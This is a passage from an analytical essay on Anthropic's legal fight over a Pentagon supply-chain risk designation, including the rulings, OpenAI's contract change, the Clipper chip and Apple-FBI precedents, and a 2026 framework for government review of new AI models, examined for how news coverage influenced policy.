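The case was still open in late November. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full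 court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The section 4713 designation remains in force.

The rulings determine what the government could lawfully do to one company. They don't settle whether coverage shapes policy more generally, which it could do in at least four ways. Threat language might make unusual measures acceptable, a public backlash might make a decision politically damaging, heavy coverage might put an issue on a legislature's agenda, and judges might defer to officials who invoke security.

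### Threat language and unusual measures

Hegseth's February post is a good test of threat language because part of it had no legal force. He wrote that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". At the March hearing, the government's lawyer agreed that this sentence had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why Hegseth had published it, the lawyer replied, "I don't know".

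The post still hurt Anthropic. The company reported that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with fears and doubts, and that deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled. Law firms told clients who worked for the government to check how much they depended on Claude. Anthropic supplied the figures and had reason to emphasize its losses, but the government did not dispute that defense contractors had begun to reconsider their reliance on the company.

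The government had never before used such a designation against an American company, which made it the kind of exceptional measure that securitization theory expects. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, called it "political theater", a show of force that "will not stick". The prediction was half right, since the designation failed under one law and survived under the other. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. *D.C. Circuit Review*, an account of the May hearing on the legal blog Notice & Comment, contrasted the designation with simply winding down the relationship.

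The theory also requires an audience to accept the threat, but the public apparently did not have to. Just before Trump imposed the ban, ITIF's respondents opposed penalizing Anthropic by an 18-point margin. Federal agencies began dropping Claude within hours because the president had ordered them to, whether or not they needed it for security work. Lin gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which would be barred from using Claude to design its website.

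Commercial caution explains the customers' reaction at least as well as persuasion does. A contractor that thought the accusation absurd would still have worried about losing military business. People who did not follow Hegseth on X learned of the threat through news coverage, but a story sympathetic to Anthropic would have alarmed them as much as a hostile one.

### Public backlash

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a policy change following criticism. Two days after OpenAI published the terms, the two sides extended the surveillance clause to commercially acquired data, which critics had pointed out it did not cover. The timing and content of the change make coincidence unlikely.

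It is harder to tell which kind of pressure worked. OpenAI was losing users, and Claude was climbing the app-store rankings. Some OpenAI employees sympathized with Anthropic, and a group of them later joined Google employees in a court brief supporting it. The Pentagon could also agree to the change without giving up much, since it had always denied planning mass surveillance. Journalists spread the criticism, but any careful reader could find the flaw in the published contract.

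OpenAI may have been especially vulnerable to criticism because Altman had said publicly that he shared Anthropic's red lines, and critics could compare the contract with that promise. According to Lawfare, xAI quickly accepted military use of Grok without restrictions, so critics had no similar promise to hold it to.

The Pentagon itself gave up much less. It accepted new wording from OpenAI, but it maintained the designation and finished removing Claude. The government also won in the D.C. Circuit, despite broad support for Anthropic there. On April 22, fifteen groups or individuals filed briefs on Anthropic's side, including former military leaders, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations and 149 former judges. The docket shows one brief for the government.

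Opponents of the Clipper chip in the 1990s got what they wanted, but their campaign was only one of the chip's problems. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Each transmission included a block of data that agents could use to find the right key. The receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try fake blocks until one passed.

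Few people bought the Clipper phones. Bad news coverage may have deterred some buyers, but a business could also reject Clipper because it cost money, had a known flaw and would not appeal to foreign customers. The government had made the standard voluntary, so Clipper needed buyers as well as political support.

The 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI doesn't show whether public pressure can change the outcome of such a case. The FBI withdrew after a third party opened the phone, so no court decided whether Apple had to help. Once the FBI could read the phone, it no longer had grounds for the order and would have had to drop the request whatever the public thought. Editorials mostly favored Apple and some polls had moved in its direction, which may have made withdrawal more attractive.

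### Congress and the review of new models

Before the San Bernardino attack, an intelligence official suggested that Congress might become friendlier to exceptional access after an act of terrorism. In April 2016, two months after the order to Apple, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein released a draft bill that would have required companies to provide readable data when a court ordered it. The draft never reached a vote.

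Heavy coverage of the Apple case may have encouraged the senators, but they also led the Senate Intelligence Committee and heard directly from security agencies. The attack would have concerned them however newspapers framed the phone dispute. The episode suggests that news attention can help prompt a proposal that still lacks majority support.

Congress also had its own information about Anthropic. Section 3252 requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees when it excludes a supplier, and Hegseth wrote to them when he signed the designation. Lin noted that Hegseth's letters did not describe any milder measures the Pentagon had considered. Lawmakers who wanted to know about alternatives would have had to ask the Pentagon or rely on reporters and the court case.

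The public dispute gave people an occasion to ask for legislation. Amodei told CBS that Congress should settle the limits on military AI, ITIF called for a law and supported the call with its poll, and Senator Coons defended the red lines. These statements show that the subject was on the political agenda. A law restricting the Pentagon would still need a majority in both chambers and the signature of the president who had banned Anthropic, or enough votes to override his veto.

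The largest change in how the government handles new models came from the executive branch. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two newest models offline. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis on Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

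"Voluntary framework" and "licensing system" are competing frames for the same arrangement, the first emphasizing what the order requires on paper and the second what a developer can expect if it releases a model against the government's wishes. After June 12, the government's actions made the second description more plausible, and journalists did not have to persuade developers of it.

The executive order came before the June shutdown, so coverage of the shutdown cannot explain the framework's origin. The growing hacking abilities of models such as Mythos and private warnings from companies such as Amazon are more direct explanations. Still, the policy was a sharp change of direction. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in court, described the administration's approach to AI safety as "haphazard at best" and noted that the administration had mostly minimized regulation in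 the name of winning a global race.

The administration's secrecy has since limited what the press and Congress can examine. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Reporters can describe individual delays and shutdowns, but without access to the rules they cannot easily show whether the government treats developers alike.

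### Deference to security claims

American judges often hesitate to overrule the executive on national security. The D.C. Circuit declined to do so in April, when it denied Anthropic's request to suspend the designation. In its *Order* (2026), the court expressly left the merits for later. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management" of military technology during a war, and decided that the government's interest was greater.

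In that decision, the judges used news coverage as evidence about Anthropic's finances. They quoted the marketing site Digiday's suggestion that refusing the Pentagon might prove "the best marketing spend in Silicon Valley for years". They also cited Amodei's remark to employees that the media and the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes". The court still accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable losses, but the favorable coverage made those losses look smaller. This reasoning was roughly similar to Landrith's complaint about a "branding coup".

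In California, the government cited news stories about Anthropic's revenue growth to argue that the designation had not damaged the company's reputation. Judge Lin gave the stories little weight because they dated from April and June, when her injunction was already protecting Anthropic.

A leak also counted against Anthropic. Amodei had called the Pentagon's statements "straight up lies" in an internal message, which The Information published on March 4. Hegseth had signed the designation the day before, so the article could not have caused it. But a month later, the D.C. Circuit cited the leaked words as a reason not to make the Pentagon keep working with Anthropic, writing that relations had deteriorated so far that Amodei had "publicly" described the Pentagon's statements that way. This is a more direct link between a news report and a government decision than any in Michael's memo, although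 it resulted from the disclosure of the message rather than from the article's framing.

Officials overstated the April decision. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, calling it a "stay" and "a resounding victory for military readiness". The court had denied Anthropic's request for a stay and said that the company raised "substantial challenges" to the designation. Readers who saw only Blanche's statement could have thought that the government had already won the case.

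Several things other than coverage could explain why the D.C. Circuit deferred more than Lin did. It was applying a broader law, and in April it was deciding only what should happen during the case. The United States was also fighting Iran. Politics may have played a part too. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* notes that Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, while Biden appointed Lin. But Henderson, a Republican appointee, sat on the April panel, which recorded no dissents, and voted against the government in September. Her votes suggest that the legal question mattered as well as the judges' politics.

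Both courts accepted the principle of deference. The D.C. Circuit cited *Trump v. Hawaii*, the 2018 Supreme Court decision that upheld Trump's travel ban. Lin cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court warned that security concerns do not justify "abdication of the judicial role", although the government won that case too. Lin objected to the lack of evidence that such broad penalties served national security. She also noted that officials had continued to discuss using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work.

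The strongest argument against Lin's ruling is that officials cannot wait for proof of sabotage before acting. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of important technology. Thayer wrote the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, and AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, is a think tank aligned with the administration. Even so, he agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. His argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why agencies with no military role had to stop using Claude.
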